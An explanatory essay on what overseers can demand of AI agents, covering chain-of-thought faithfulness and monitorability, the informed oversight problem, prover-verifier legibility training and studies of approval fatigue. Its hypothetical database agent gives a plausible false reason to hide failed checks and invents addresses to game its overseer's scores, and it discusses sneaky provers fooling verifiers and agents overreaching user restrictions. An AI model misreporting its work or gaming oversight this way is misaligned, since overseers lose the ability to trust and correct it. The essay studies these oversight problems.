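# How much explanation an overseer can demand from an AI agent

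## Agents, overseers and the demand for reasons

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in pursuit of a task, such as running commands, buying goods or sending messages. If someone asks a chatbot how to bake a cake, it gives them a recipe and they decide what to do with it, whereas an agent given the same request may order the ingredients. This saves effort, but a mistake may take effect before anyone reads about it. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues from the time of GPT-4, describes a hypothetical user outside Japan who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

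The white paper treats a system as having more agency the better it can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". The limited supervision creates a difficulty, because the less a person watches an agent work, the more they depend on some account of what it did and why.

The overseer is whoever may approve, question, stop or correct an agent's actions. This is often the user, but it may be a colleague, the company that runs the product or another AI system. A common tool is the approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse one action before it happens. A prompt might read "Delete the folder *archive_old*?", with buttons for yes and no. An overseer can press yes without knowing what the folder contains or why the agent wants to delete it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn that some automated systems include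 a human only as a formality, and that their design leaves no room for the human's judgement.

*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, identifies the pace, scale and opacity of AI agents as obstacles to supervising them. These features also hinder the obvious remedy, which is to ask agents for their reasons.

### A firm moves its customer records

Suppose a firm gives an agent the job of moving its customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent takes 400 actions and finishes in one day. Most actions copy batches of records, convert dates and addresses to a new format, or run checks, and the firm can undo any of these while the old database still exists. Four actions are irreversible. The agent emails every customer about the change, cancels the contract with the old hosting company, erases the old backups and finally erases the old database.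 The overseer is an operations manager who has one hour to spare.

The manager could divide the hour evenly, at nine seconds per action, or spend it only on the four irreversible actions, at fifteen minutes each. Neither plan is obviously right. Around midday the agent leaves 30 records out of the new database because it takes them for duplicates. This is harmless until the evening, when the agent erases the only other copy and makes the omission permanent.

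### What the overseer might receive

The manager asks why the 30 records are missing. The agent answers, "I matched customers by email address, and these 30 had the same address as records I had already copied." This is an explanation, an account of why the agent acted as it did, whether or not the action was right. It can be accurate even if the agent made a mistake, for instance because married couples often share an email address. A justification is an explanation offered to show that the action was acceptable, with grounds the overseer could check. Here it would have to cite the instruction to drop duplicates and list the 30 pairs, with names and dates of birth side by side.

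*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) draws on research into how people explain things to each other and lists several uses of an explanation. Some concern learning or teaching how a decision works, one concerns blame, and the last is "justification and persuasion". That pairing is a reason for caution, since people who offer a justification usually want the listener to accept it.

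A trace is the record of an agent's steps shown to an overseer. It may contain the plan, the actions, summaries and screenshots. A trace can be complete without explaining why the agent acted as it did. For example, a log of all 400 commands an agent ran, with their times, would show that it skipped 30 records at 12:10, but the overseer would have to guess why.

Reasons are more likely to appear in the chain of thought, the text a language model writes while working towards an answer or action, but an overseer does not always see that text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish four levels of access: the model's internal computation, the raw reasoning text, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and the explanation written for the user. Each step away from the computation can lose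 information. For example, a summary may leave out the sentence expressing doubt about the model's matching rule, making the decision look more settled than it was. Li and colleagues worked only with the first two levels, so they argued that summaries can lose information but did not measure the loss.

Even the raw text may not give the real reason. Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasons match what actually produced the action. Suppose the agent postpones copying a large table until the evening and says the network is quieter then. The manager can confirm this, and it is a good justification for the delay. But the agent actually postponed the copy because the table had twice failed a check and waiting would keep the failure out of the midday progress report.

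*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an account is to people. Its example is a system with an extra component that developers train to write explanations, using explanations written by humans. Such training rewards text that sounds right, but nothing in it ties the text to the decision. The paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful account may be the worst case. With the postponed table, for instance, a clumsy excuse would at least have prompted another question. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests of faithfulness. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

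Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict properties of an agent's behaviour from what it is allowed to see. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives harmfulness as an example of such a property. Monitorability does not require the agent to give faithful reasons, or any reasons. For example, a monitor that sees only the log can easily recognise a command that erases a database. Faithful reasons may not be enough either, since a manager might be unable to follow a fully faithful account of an obscure date-conversion fault.

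Li and colleagues ran two studies that illustrate the gap. In one, a language model analysed computer code for security flaws. The researchers found a direction in its internal activity associated with identifying a flaw. Suppressing it changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random directions. This is some evidence that the stated reasoning was connected to the answer, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance. A jury of three other models then judged the analyses, given the code, the reasoning and the correct answer. It agreed with the human verdict 42 per cent of the time, whereas calling every analysis correct would have given 53 per cent agreement. In one case, the jury accepted a claimed memory error that could not occur.

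The second study gave models factual questions with a hint attributed to an authority. A monitor correctly identified which answers the hint had changed, but a simple rule that looked only at the final answers did as well. Seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism, and nobody established that the reasoning was faithful. The samples are small, but an overseer cannot assume that a model's reasoning is faithful just because a monitor can detect a hint's effect.

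### Four settings of a demand

"The agent must explain itself" is not yet a usable instruction. Whoever issues it has to settle four things:

- which actions the demand covers
- when the answer is due: before the action, after it, or only on request
- how deep the answer goes
- what form it takes.

On coverage, Shavit and colleagues argue that some decisions, such as a large and irreversible payment, may be too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of error, and that a user should approve these first. They note that the user needs enough context to understand what the approval will do, and that a user who faces many requests must decide each one quickly and can end up approving them without real review. Approval fatigue, the decline in an overseer's attention as approval prompts accumulate, makes this worse. In the database case, reasons for all 400 actions would use up the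 attention that the four irreversible ones need. Legal duties may also fix part of the coverage in advance.

What an overseer can do with an explanation depends on when it arrives. Manheim and Homewood reserve "control" for operational measures that act before or during a system's operation, and use "oversight" for governance and for review after the fact. Oversight can detect and repair a failure, but to prevent one it has to trigger some form of control. A manager who learns why an agent erased the backups only after they are gone can do little except assign blame. For less serious actions, Shavit and colleagues propose a ledger, a running list of the agent's actions and its reasoning for them. A ledger slows the work much less than approval prompts do, and they sensibly add that actions open only to later review should be easier to reverse.

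Explaining behaviour only on request seems to require the least work, since the agent writes only the explanations somebody wants. But according to the white paper, an overseer cannot simply ask an agent to justify its behaviour afterwards, because the agent is likely to confabulate, that is, to make up a plausible story with no basis in what happened. This objection is weaker for reasons that the agent recorded at the time and the overseer reads later, although those may not reflect its actual reasoning either.

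The form of an agent's explanations matters because there can be so much to read. Shavit and colleagues favour making an agent's activity legible, so that users can spot errors and see when the agent is pursuing the wrong goal. They describe the chain of thought as a "convenient source of truth" about how a system reached its decision, but concede that models sometimes do not rely on it. They also note that agents were already producing thousands of words per action. At only 1,000 words each, the 400 actions would leave the manager with 400,000 words to read, about the length of four novels. A one-line reason, a completed form or a list of evidence would be shorter, but each would leave something out. The white paper offers its practices as starting points and does not test them. One question it leaves open is how a user can pick out, from many actions, the ones most likely to be mistaken.

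### Where the questions stop

Depth is the hardest setting to choose, because an overseer can question every reason the agent gives. An agent might say that it erased the old database because the new one was complete, and that it believes this because both held the same number of records. The overseer can then ask why an equal number shows that the contents are right. The ancient sceptics saw that such a series must continue for ever, return to a claim already made, or stop at something the speaker asserts without further support.

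The series also branches. If each answer rests on *b* further claims, and the overseer questions all of them down to depth *d*, one action produces 1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*<sup>*d*</sup> answers. Two claims behind each answer and three rounds of follow-up produce 15 answers. For the four irreversible actions, the manager would receive 60 answers and could give each one a minute, with no time left for the other 396 actions. For all 400 actions, the manager would receive 6,000 answers and have 0.6 seconds for each.

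So somebody has to decide where the questions stop. Good stopping points include an instruction the overseer gave, a rule the firm adopted before the work began, and a fact the overseer can check without the agent's help, such as a record count the manager runs personally. Limiting the number of questions saves just as much time, but the last claim then rests on the agent's word. Even an independent check covers only what it measures, so equal counts would not reveal that the agent had swapped two columns.

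### When the agent knows more than the overseer

All these stopping points assume that the overseer can judge what it finds there. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls the general difficulty the informed oversight problem. To judge a proposed action well, an overseer would have to know everything the agent knows about how good that action is. One of his examples is an agent that must produce original art. The overseer cannot tell from the finished picture whether the agent copied it. The overseer can inspect a list of any pictures the agent looked up while it worked, but there may be no such list for pictures it absorbed in training. Another example is an agent that defends a computer network. An overseer could see every bit that crosses the network and still fail to recognise an attack.

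Christiano imagines an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with physics that no human can follow. The overseer can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse whatever they do not understand and give up a large class of things the system could do.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* considers an agent that learns to earn high scores from an overseer. Maximising the score amounts to maximising how good the agent's actions really are by the overseer's standards if the score is an efficient estimate relative to the agent, meaning roughly that the agent cannot predict the overseer's errors. Suppose a manager wants an agent to fix damaged customer addresses. Repairing them one by one is worth 8, and filling the gaps with invented addresses is worth 1. The manager, who can see only whether the fields are full, gives the repair 7 and the invention 9 because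 the invention is quicker. An agent that can predict those scores will invent addresses. Arbital adds that the problem can arise even when the overseer is more intelligent than the agent, partly because the agent did the work and may know things about it that the overseer does not.

Requiring a justification along with the action narrows this gap only if the justification gives the overseer the missing knowledge. The requirement also gives the agent a second way to raise its score, by making a bad action sound good. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes the related argument that when agents carry out safety research, optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. How much this matters depends on how strongly training rewards an agent for winning the overseer's approval. Even without that pressure, an agent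 may know things that its overseer cannot assess.

More time does not always help either. Manheim and Homewood distinguish two causes of failed review. Reviewers may make mistakes that further review can catch, or they may lack the understanding needed to find a given type of failure, in which case further review does not help. With a second hour, the manager might notice that the 30 "duplicates" include married couples. But if the error lies in how the old system encoded its dates, and only the agent has worked out that encoding, the manager may still miss it after the second hour.

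## What producing a justification costs the agent

Suppose the firm tells its agent to justify all 400 actions in a form the operations manager can check. The agent then has to write more text for each action, so the job uses more computing and finishes later. The agent may also do the work less well, because training a model to be easy to check can lower the share of answers it gets right. And it may avoid some good actions, such as copying the records by a quicker method that the manager has never heard of.

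These burdens are easy to confuse, and a technique that reduces one often adds to another. Some are also harder to detect than others. Computing and delay are easy to measure, but a loss of accuracy shows up only if someone compares the agent with one that never had to be checkable, and an action the agent decided against may leave no sign.

### Computing and delay

A language model writes its chain of thought in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The computing it uses grows with the number of tokens and the size of the model, so a developer who wants better answers can use a larger model or let a smaller one write for longer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares these options. OpenAI trained a family of models, and the computing used for pretraining, the initial stage of learning from a large body of data, varied a hundredfold across them. It then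 trained each model with reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on the same maths, science and coding tasks, and ran it at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that governs how much the model writes before it answers.

OpenAI compared how easy the models were to monitor at points where they had the same average score on three tests of science, maths and programming, so that differences in size would not be confused with differences in ability. It found that a developer who plans to run a large model at low effort can usually get similar ability from a smaller model at higher effort. A monitor that reads the smaller model's chain of thought predicts its behaviour better.

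The likely reason is that a large model does more computation for every token it writes, so more of its reasoning can take place in its activations (the numbers that pass through the network) without appearing as text. A small model has to write down more of the intermediate steps to solve the same problem. This result was not certain in advance, since OpenAI notes that smaller models may also be worse at using a chain of thought.

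OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" in two slightly different ways for what a developer gives up to get more monitorability. In the first, the tax is the extra computing that a small model uses when it reasons at length. The second assumes that the developer will use that extra computing either way. Using it for longer reasoning from the large model would add the most ability, while using it on the small model gives far more monitorability but slightly less ability, and the tax is the ability lost. OpenAI calls this loss small but shows it only on a chart, without giving a single figure.

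Suppose a large model uses 10 units of computing per token and writes 300 tokens before each action, for a total of 3,000 units. A smaller model uses 1 unit per token but needs 4,000 tokens to decide equally well, so it uses 4,000 units, a third more. The difference in delay can be much larger. If the large model writes 50 tokens a second and the small one 100, the large model takes 6 seconds per action and the small one takes 40. Over the agent's 400 actions, that is 40 minutes for the large model and almost four and a half hours for the small one.

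OpenAI did not consider elapsed time, though it concedes that time may affect some decisions about which model to deploy. This omission matters more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent often has to finish one action before it can start the next. OpenAI also trained each model only once, so a single odd training run could distort the pattern, and its medium-sized model fell well off the trend. The ability tests resembled the training tasks, so the trade-off might be better or worse on unfamiliar work, such as moving a particular firm's customer records.

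Developers have a commercial reason to make models write less. OpenAI found that models that think longer tend to be easier to monitor, and it warns that limiting reasoning length encourages models to reason less. Two of its large reinforcement learning runs did not noticeably reduce monitorability, but it treats these as only two data points.

A firm may not need long reasoning from its model on every action. OpenAI asked a model a follow-up question after it had answered, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", with its original reasoning still in context. Giving the monitor the new reasoning improved its predictions, especially when the model had reasoned little the first time. A firm could therefore use extra computing only for the actions it wants to inspect. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw the follow-up answer without the reasoning behind it, so this saving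 in computing depends on access to the chain of thought. OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

Training may also reduce the extra compute that justification requires. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes further training that encourages a model to keep information about its output in its chain of thought, without specifying which behaviour a monitor will later look for. This restored much of the monitorability that models had lost through compression or through pressure from a monitor. It also made the behaviour of models without such losses easier to predict on three safety benchmarks. A developer does this training once, whereas longer reasoning takes extra compute at every action. If this result extends to agents at work, the tax OpenAI charted reflects how those models were trained and could fall.

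### Accuracy given up for checkability

A monitor may see from a chain of thought that a model is honestly trying to solve a problem, yet be unable to tell whether the solution is right. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied how easy a model's solutions to grade-school maths problems are to check. They first trained a model only to reach correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each question in several ways at once, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answers were right.

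Their remedy was a training game, adapted from one that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. A helpful prover writes correct solutions, and a sneaky prover writes wrong solutions that look correct. A verifier, which is a much smaller model, reads a solution and scores how convincing it is. A single model plays both provers, and its instructions tell it which role to take. The training goes in rounds:

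1. The researchers train the verifier on a balanced mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, so that it learns to give the correct ones higher scores.
2. They train the prover against this verifier. In the helpful role, the prover earns rewards for solutions that are correct and convincing. In the sneaky role, it earns them for solutions that are wrong and convincing.
3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training material, including the sneaky ones, and start the next round with fresh copies of both models.

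The game is designed to have two properties. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Ideally, the verifier, which scores solutions from 0 to 1, gives every helpful solution a 1 and every wrong one a 0. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the game reaches equilibrium exactly when both properties hold, though real models only approximate this.

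The training includes a sneaky prover because a prover rewarded for high scores could learn what the verifier tends to get wrong. The same problem arose with the manager who scored invented addresses above real repairs. The sneaky prover is trained to find such weaknesses, and the next verifier trains on what it found. In later rounds, the sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler, and it needed more training to fool the verifier.

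Rewards had to favour persuasion more than the theory suggests. In theory, a helpful prover's correct solution should always receive a higher reward than an incorrect one. In the version that worked best, every solution the verifier scored below average received the same penalty, even if it was correct. A helpful prover therefore had little to gain from a correct method that the verifier could not follow.

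The verifier's size also mattered. Training went similarly when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it stopped becoming harder to fool from round to round, and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems. Still, the results suggest that a verifier can be far weaker than the model it checks, though not arbitrarily weak.

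The researchers then tested whether solutions written for a small model were also easier for people to check. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements. The contractors were slower and less accurate on solutions from the model trained only for correct answers. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, reported that the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on these as on less optimised solutions. The contractors became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions as the rounds went on. By the end, they were as good at judging those solutions as they were at judging ones from the model at the start of training, which had solved far fewer problems.

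People also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes in later rounds, but the evidence is weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected their judgements. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

Training a model to give answers that a weaker checker can verify can make it less accurate, a loss known as the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the accuracy of a model trained this way, called the helpful prover, at 60 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the model trained only to be correct, so the helpful prover failed on twice as many problems. If an agent's decisions suffered in the same way, its justifications would be clearer to an overseer but its actions would be worse.

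Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their experiment overstated the tax because the prover had to use the same text to work out an answer and to convince the verifier. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to turn that reasoning into a proof.

### A separate translator

Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver to get maths answers right and then left it unchanged. They trained a translator to rewrite the solver's work so that a small verifier could check it, and penalised it for changing the answer. A sneaky version of the translator was given the correct answer, so that it could avoid it, and argued for a different one. The verifier learned to tell the two translators' work apart as before. The translator also lost reward for a convincing proof of an answer the solver got wrong.

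On a test of 1,024 problems, the solver got 57.0 per cent right, and 56.9 per cent of the translated solutions were correct. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time. In Kim and Lee's own version of the ordinary game, where one prover does both jobs, the prover got 22.3 per cent right.

The first comparison is more reliable than the second. A translator that keeps nearly every answer must keep nearly all of the accuracy. But the 22.3 per cent comes from a reproduction that differed from the original in its models, its rewards and how the verifier learned. It also ran for only four rounds, while the translator had eight. Kim and Lee point out that the ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may have been another main cause of its poor score. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how large the legibility tax would be for a well-built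 single prover.

Kim and Lee also did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They observed from samples that the translations generally became shorter and better structured. The human tests by Kirchner and colleagues do not fill this gap, because they used a different game and different models. Kim and Lee's models were also small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) for the solver and translator and 1.5 billion for the verifier. When they tried a verifier a third as large, they saw little improvement in legibility.

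Even if the method works as hoped, someone has to train the translator, and the system has to write a second text for every solution that needs checking. The firm avoids most of the loss in accuracy by using more computing.

A harder problem is that a translation can keep the solver's answer without keeping its reasons. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. They instruct the translator to use the same reasoning, but the reward depends only on the answers and the verifier's score. In one of their samples, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. The solver multiplies 42 by 3 to get 126, adds the original 42 and answers 168. After eight rounds of training, the translator still works out the 126 and leaves out the addition, but still answers 168. The sneaky translator goes through the same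 two steps and answers 126.

The two texts give the same support for different answers. To tell which answer is right, a reader has to notice that the question asked for a total and do the missing sum. This single sample does not show how often steps disappear, but it shows that an argument can be broken even when 99.8 per cent of answers match.

For a maths problem, the loss may not matter much. Kirchner and colleagues define a legible solution as one that can be verified, regardless of how the model arrived at it, so any sound proof will do. An agent's overseer often also wants to know why the agent acted as it did. A translator could turn the database agent's excuse for postponing the large table into a checkable argument about network traffic. The argument would be correct, but the overseer still wouldn't know about the table's failed checks.

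Both games also need known correct answers for training, which nobody has for a question such as whether the agent should cancel the hosting contract today or wait a week. Kirchner and colleagues expected their method to be less relevant where correct answers are too hard or expensive to collect. They also noted that some conclusions are difficult to justify in words. For example, people recognise a face easily but struggle to explain how they know whose it is.

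### Doing what the overseer expects

An agent can avoid some of the work of explaining itself by choosing actions that need little explanation. Christiano's overseer refuses any particle accelerator they cannot understand, and so gives up a whole class of useful designs. In a milder case, the agent itself decides whether a better action is worth the effort of explaining it.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, turned this choice into a planning problem. Their robot has a model of its task, which contains the starting situation, the goal and the cost and effect of each possible action. The human has a separate model of what the robot can do, and it may be out of date. A plan is explicable if it is close to what the human would expect, given that model. If the robot prefers some other plan, it can explain it by telling the human facts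 that correct their model until the plan looks like the best one there too. The robot chooses its plan π by this rule:

π = arg min<sub>π</sub> { |ℰ| + α × |*C*(π, *M*<sup>R</sup>) − *C*<sup>∗</sup><sub>*M*<sup>R</sup></sub>| }

Here |ℰ| is the length of the explanation, counted in facts. *C*(π, *M*<sup>R</sup>) is the cost of the plan in the robot's own model, and *C*<sup>∗</sup><sub>*M*<sup>R</sup></sub> is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. α sets how many facts one unit of extra plan cost is worth. The robot must be able to carry out the plan, and the plan must be the best one in the human's model after the explanation corrects that model. If α is zero, the robot chooses the plan that needs the shortest explanation. If α is large, the robot follows its own lowest-cost plan and gives the shortest explanation that justifies it.

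In their main demonstration, a robot has to photograph a certain spot in a damaged building, and a commander outside has a map from before the damage. The commander expects the robot to take a passage that is now blocked. The robot could clear rubble from another route, which is harder but requires it to report only one fact, that the expected passage is closed. Or it could take an easier route through collapsed walls and report three facts, the closed passage and two new openings. If clearing the rubble costs *d* more than the easier route, the totals are 1 + α*d* and 3, so the robot clears the rubble whenever α*d* is less than 2.

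Chakraborti and colleagues also report average explanation lengths and plan costs for three kinds of plan. Putting these averages into their rule shows how the choice changes with α. In each column, the agent chooses the kind of plan with the lowest total.

| Plan | Facts to explain | Plan cost | Total at α = 0.1 | Total at α = 0.3 | Total at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's cheapest plan | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
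| Balanced plan | 1 | 8.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Expected plan | 0 | 16 | 1.05 | 3.15 | 10.5 |

At α = 0.1, the robot picks the expected plan because that plan needs no explanation, even though its cost is almost three times that of the lowest-cost plan. It picks the expected plan whenever α is below about 0.13 and the lowest-cost plan whenever α is above 0.5. The averages come from different sets of problems, so the totals illustrate the rule and do not describe any one mission.

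The agent's choice depends on α, which the designer sets. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover, which may have so little bandwidth that it should prefer expected plans. An agent in an office can easily send three more sentences, so if the designer counts only the burden on the agent, α should be high and the agent should nearly always take the better action and explain it. The case for expected actions is stronger if reading explanations uses up the overseer's attention, but the rule doesn't account for that.

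The rule also causes losses that the overseer cannot see. Suppose the manager expects the agent to copy the customer records table by table, which takes nine hours. Copying the underlying files would take five, but the manager would need to learn three facts about the old system to see why it is safe. An agent with a low α chooses the nine-hour method. The manager sees a familiar plan, has no reason to ask about it, and never learns that another method would have saved four hours.

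Finding the right combination of plan and explanation also takes computing, because the planner searches through possible corrections to the human's model and each one creates a new planning problem. In one test with a robot bartender, the search took about 19 seconds when the human's model differed from the robot's in two respects. With ten differences, it took 5,576 seconds (about an hour and a half) and produced an explanation of six facts. A short justification can therefore take more computing to produce than a long one.

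These experiments used hand-built planning models and assumed that the robot knew exactly what the human believed. An agent built on a language model would usually have to guess. Baier, Keane and colleagues, in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, say that very little work has applied this way of correcting a human's model to reinforcement learning agents. They add that a plan with hundreds of steps is hard to communicate, even without the reasons for it. But they also note that an agent can treat explaining as one more action. It could then decide when to explain, which the 2017 rule does not cover, as well as how much.

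Chakraborti and colleagues tested their idea on 27 people, who played the commander and judged whether a robot's routes were the best available. Players gained 50 points for a correct judgement and lost 20 for an incorrect one and 5 for each explanation they requested. They asked for explanations much less often when the robot followed the plan they expected. Balanced plans needed shorter explanations, but players questioned them about as often as the robot's optimal plans, because both looked wrong on the old map.

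Players asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when a plan was already the best one on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attributed this to scoring that rewarded caution and to the difficulty of working out whether a route is optimal. They concluded that the rule should also count the human's effort in analysing plans and explanations.

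## What reading justifications costs the overseer

The operations manager has one hour to review the agent's 400 actions. If the agent writes 100 words to justify each one, the manager has 40,000 words to read. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combines 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimates that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, the justifications take 2 hours and 48 minutes to read. In one hour, the manager could read 142 of them, or all 400 if the agent kept each one to 35 words.

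This estimate leaves out the time spent checking. A claim that both databases hold 48,210 records takes a second or two to read, but a manager who wants to confirm it has to open both databases and run the counts. If checking takes one minute per action, it adds 6 hours and 40 minutes. Justifications full of record counts and date formats are probably also slower to read than ordinary non-fiction.

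Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how long people take to decide on an agent's requests. Eighty volunteers each approved or refused 12 actions in office tasks such as email and purchasing. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set. One group of 20 saw only a short description of each action, and their median decision took 16.3 seconds. Another group of 20 also saw the exact details of the action, the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier actions. Their median decision took 38.6 seconds, and they found the work more demanding, scoring it 44 on a standard workload questionnaire, compared with 27 in the first group. They also approved fewer of the forbidden actions, 32.5 per cent compared with 55 per cent.

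At these speeds, 400 decisions would take the manager 1 hour and 49 minutes with short descriptions and 4 hours and 17 minutes with full logs. Layout makes some difference. Another group saw the same facts as the log readers, arranged around the effect of the proposed action, and took 33.2 seconds per decision. The groups were small and the sessions lasted about 20 minutes, so the manager might be slower or less careful by the third hour.

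### Attention over a long session

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's announcement about its coding agent, reports a much larger experiment on people who had to answer many prompts in a row. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to approve or refuse the agent's commands in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

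The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic also tested auto mode, in which an automated check reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as too risky, on the same commands. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only 6 that it allowed. That leaves 110 dangerous commands that both allowed.

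The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as they went on, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This matters for a job like the database move, where the agent erases the old records last and a manager approving every step would reach that request after almost 400 others.

These results call for caution because Anthropic was testing its own product and published them in the announcement that made the product the default. The testers were not working on their own code, so a destructive command could not harm their own work. A developer with a week's work in the folder might check more carefully. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

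Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If it did not, testers who had already answered 50 prompts might have differed from the rest, for instance by clicking faster, and that difference, rather than fatigue, could explain some of the fall from 17 to 5 per cent. The comparison with auto mode also covers only dangerous commands. A check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones, so a fair comparison would also count the harmless commands that the testers and auto mode each refused.

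In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep an agent safe. He also pointed out that auto mode still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

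Anthropic also offers some evidence from real work. It used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions where users approved actions by hand, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. Anthropic did not assign people to one mode or the other, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

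Even the fresh testers did much worse than the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study, who refused 45 per cent of the forbidden actions when they saw only a short description. One likely reason is that half of the requests the volunteers saw were forbidden, so they soon had reason to expect them, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single planted command among ordinary ones. Most overseers of a well-behaved agent also see forbidden requests only rarely.

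### What a high approval rate shows

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. It concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that a rate this high suggests many users approve prompts without reading them.

The approval rate alone cannot show whether a user reads the prompts carefully. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 prompts and the user should refuse 30 of them. A careful user refuses only those 30 and approves 97 per cent. A user who reads nothing and refuses 3 per cent at random also approves 97 per cent, but lets about 29 of the 30 bad actions through. If only 2 of the 1,000 prompts were dangerous, a 97 per cent approval rate would mean the user had refused at least 28 harmless ones.

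Distinguishing careful users from careless ones requires knowing which prompts were dangerous. The researchers in Anthropic's experiment knew this because they planted the dangerous command themselves, so their experiment is better evidence of inattention than the 97 per cent figure.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, a much higher rate than for its other requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely, which is plausible. But users might also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, or because reading it makes them realise they asked for the wrong thing. A plan also contains more to disagree with than a command to list the files in a folder.

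Reading a high approval rate as trust would be equally risky. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Somebody who approves the same kind of command 50 times may just want to get on with the job.

Fatigue does not explain every bad approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. Participants in that group personally approved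 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through.

These participants answered an average of only 10.9 prompts each, so they had little time to tire. Some may not have noticed that an action went beyond the request, and others may not have minded. The rules also saved less effort than you would expect from the number of prompts. People who approved every action individually answered 18 prompts, but the group with rules did not spend reliably less time in total once Yan included the time spent setting the rules.

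### A model of a tiring reviewer

If people become less reliable as prompts accumulate, a firm could make its agent more dangerous by asking for more approvals. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simple model of this possibility. An automated guard scores the risk of each action, lets low-scoring actions run and sends the others to a human reviewer. The reviewer's reliability *r* is the chance of catching a dangerous action. It depends on ℓ, the number of actions sent for review so far:

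*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

*C* is the reviewing capacity, the number of requests an overseer can examine in a period before reliability falls. The overseer catches everything up to that number. Each further request lowers reliability by 2 percentage points, to a minimum of 20 per cent. If *C* is 25, reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6 at the 45th request and reaches the minimum of 0.2 at the 65th.

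Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which Turan had labelled as needing approval or a block. A dangerous action can get through if the guard lets it run or if the guard sends it to a reviewer who is too tired to notice. When the guard sends more actions for review, it lets fewer dangerous ones run, but the reviewer tires and misses more. Turan varied the guard's threshold to find the setting that let the least danger through.

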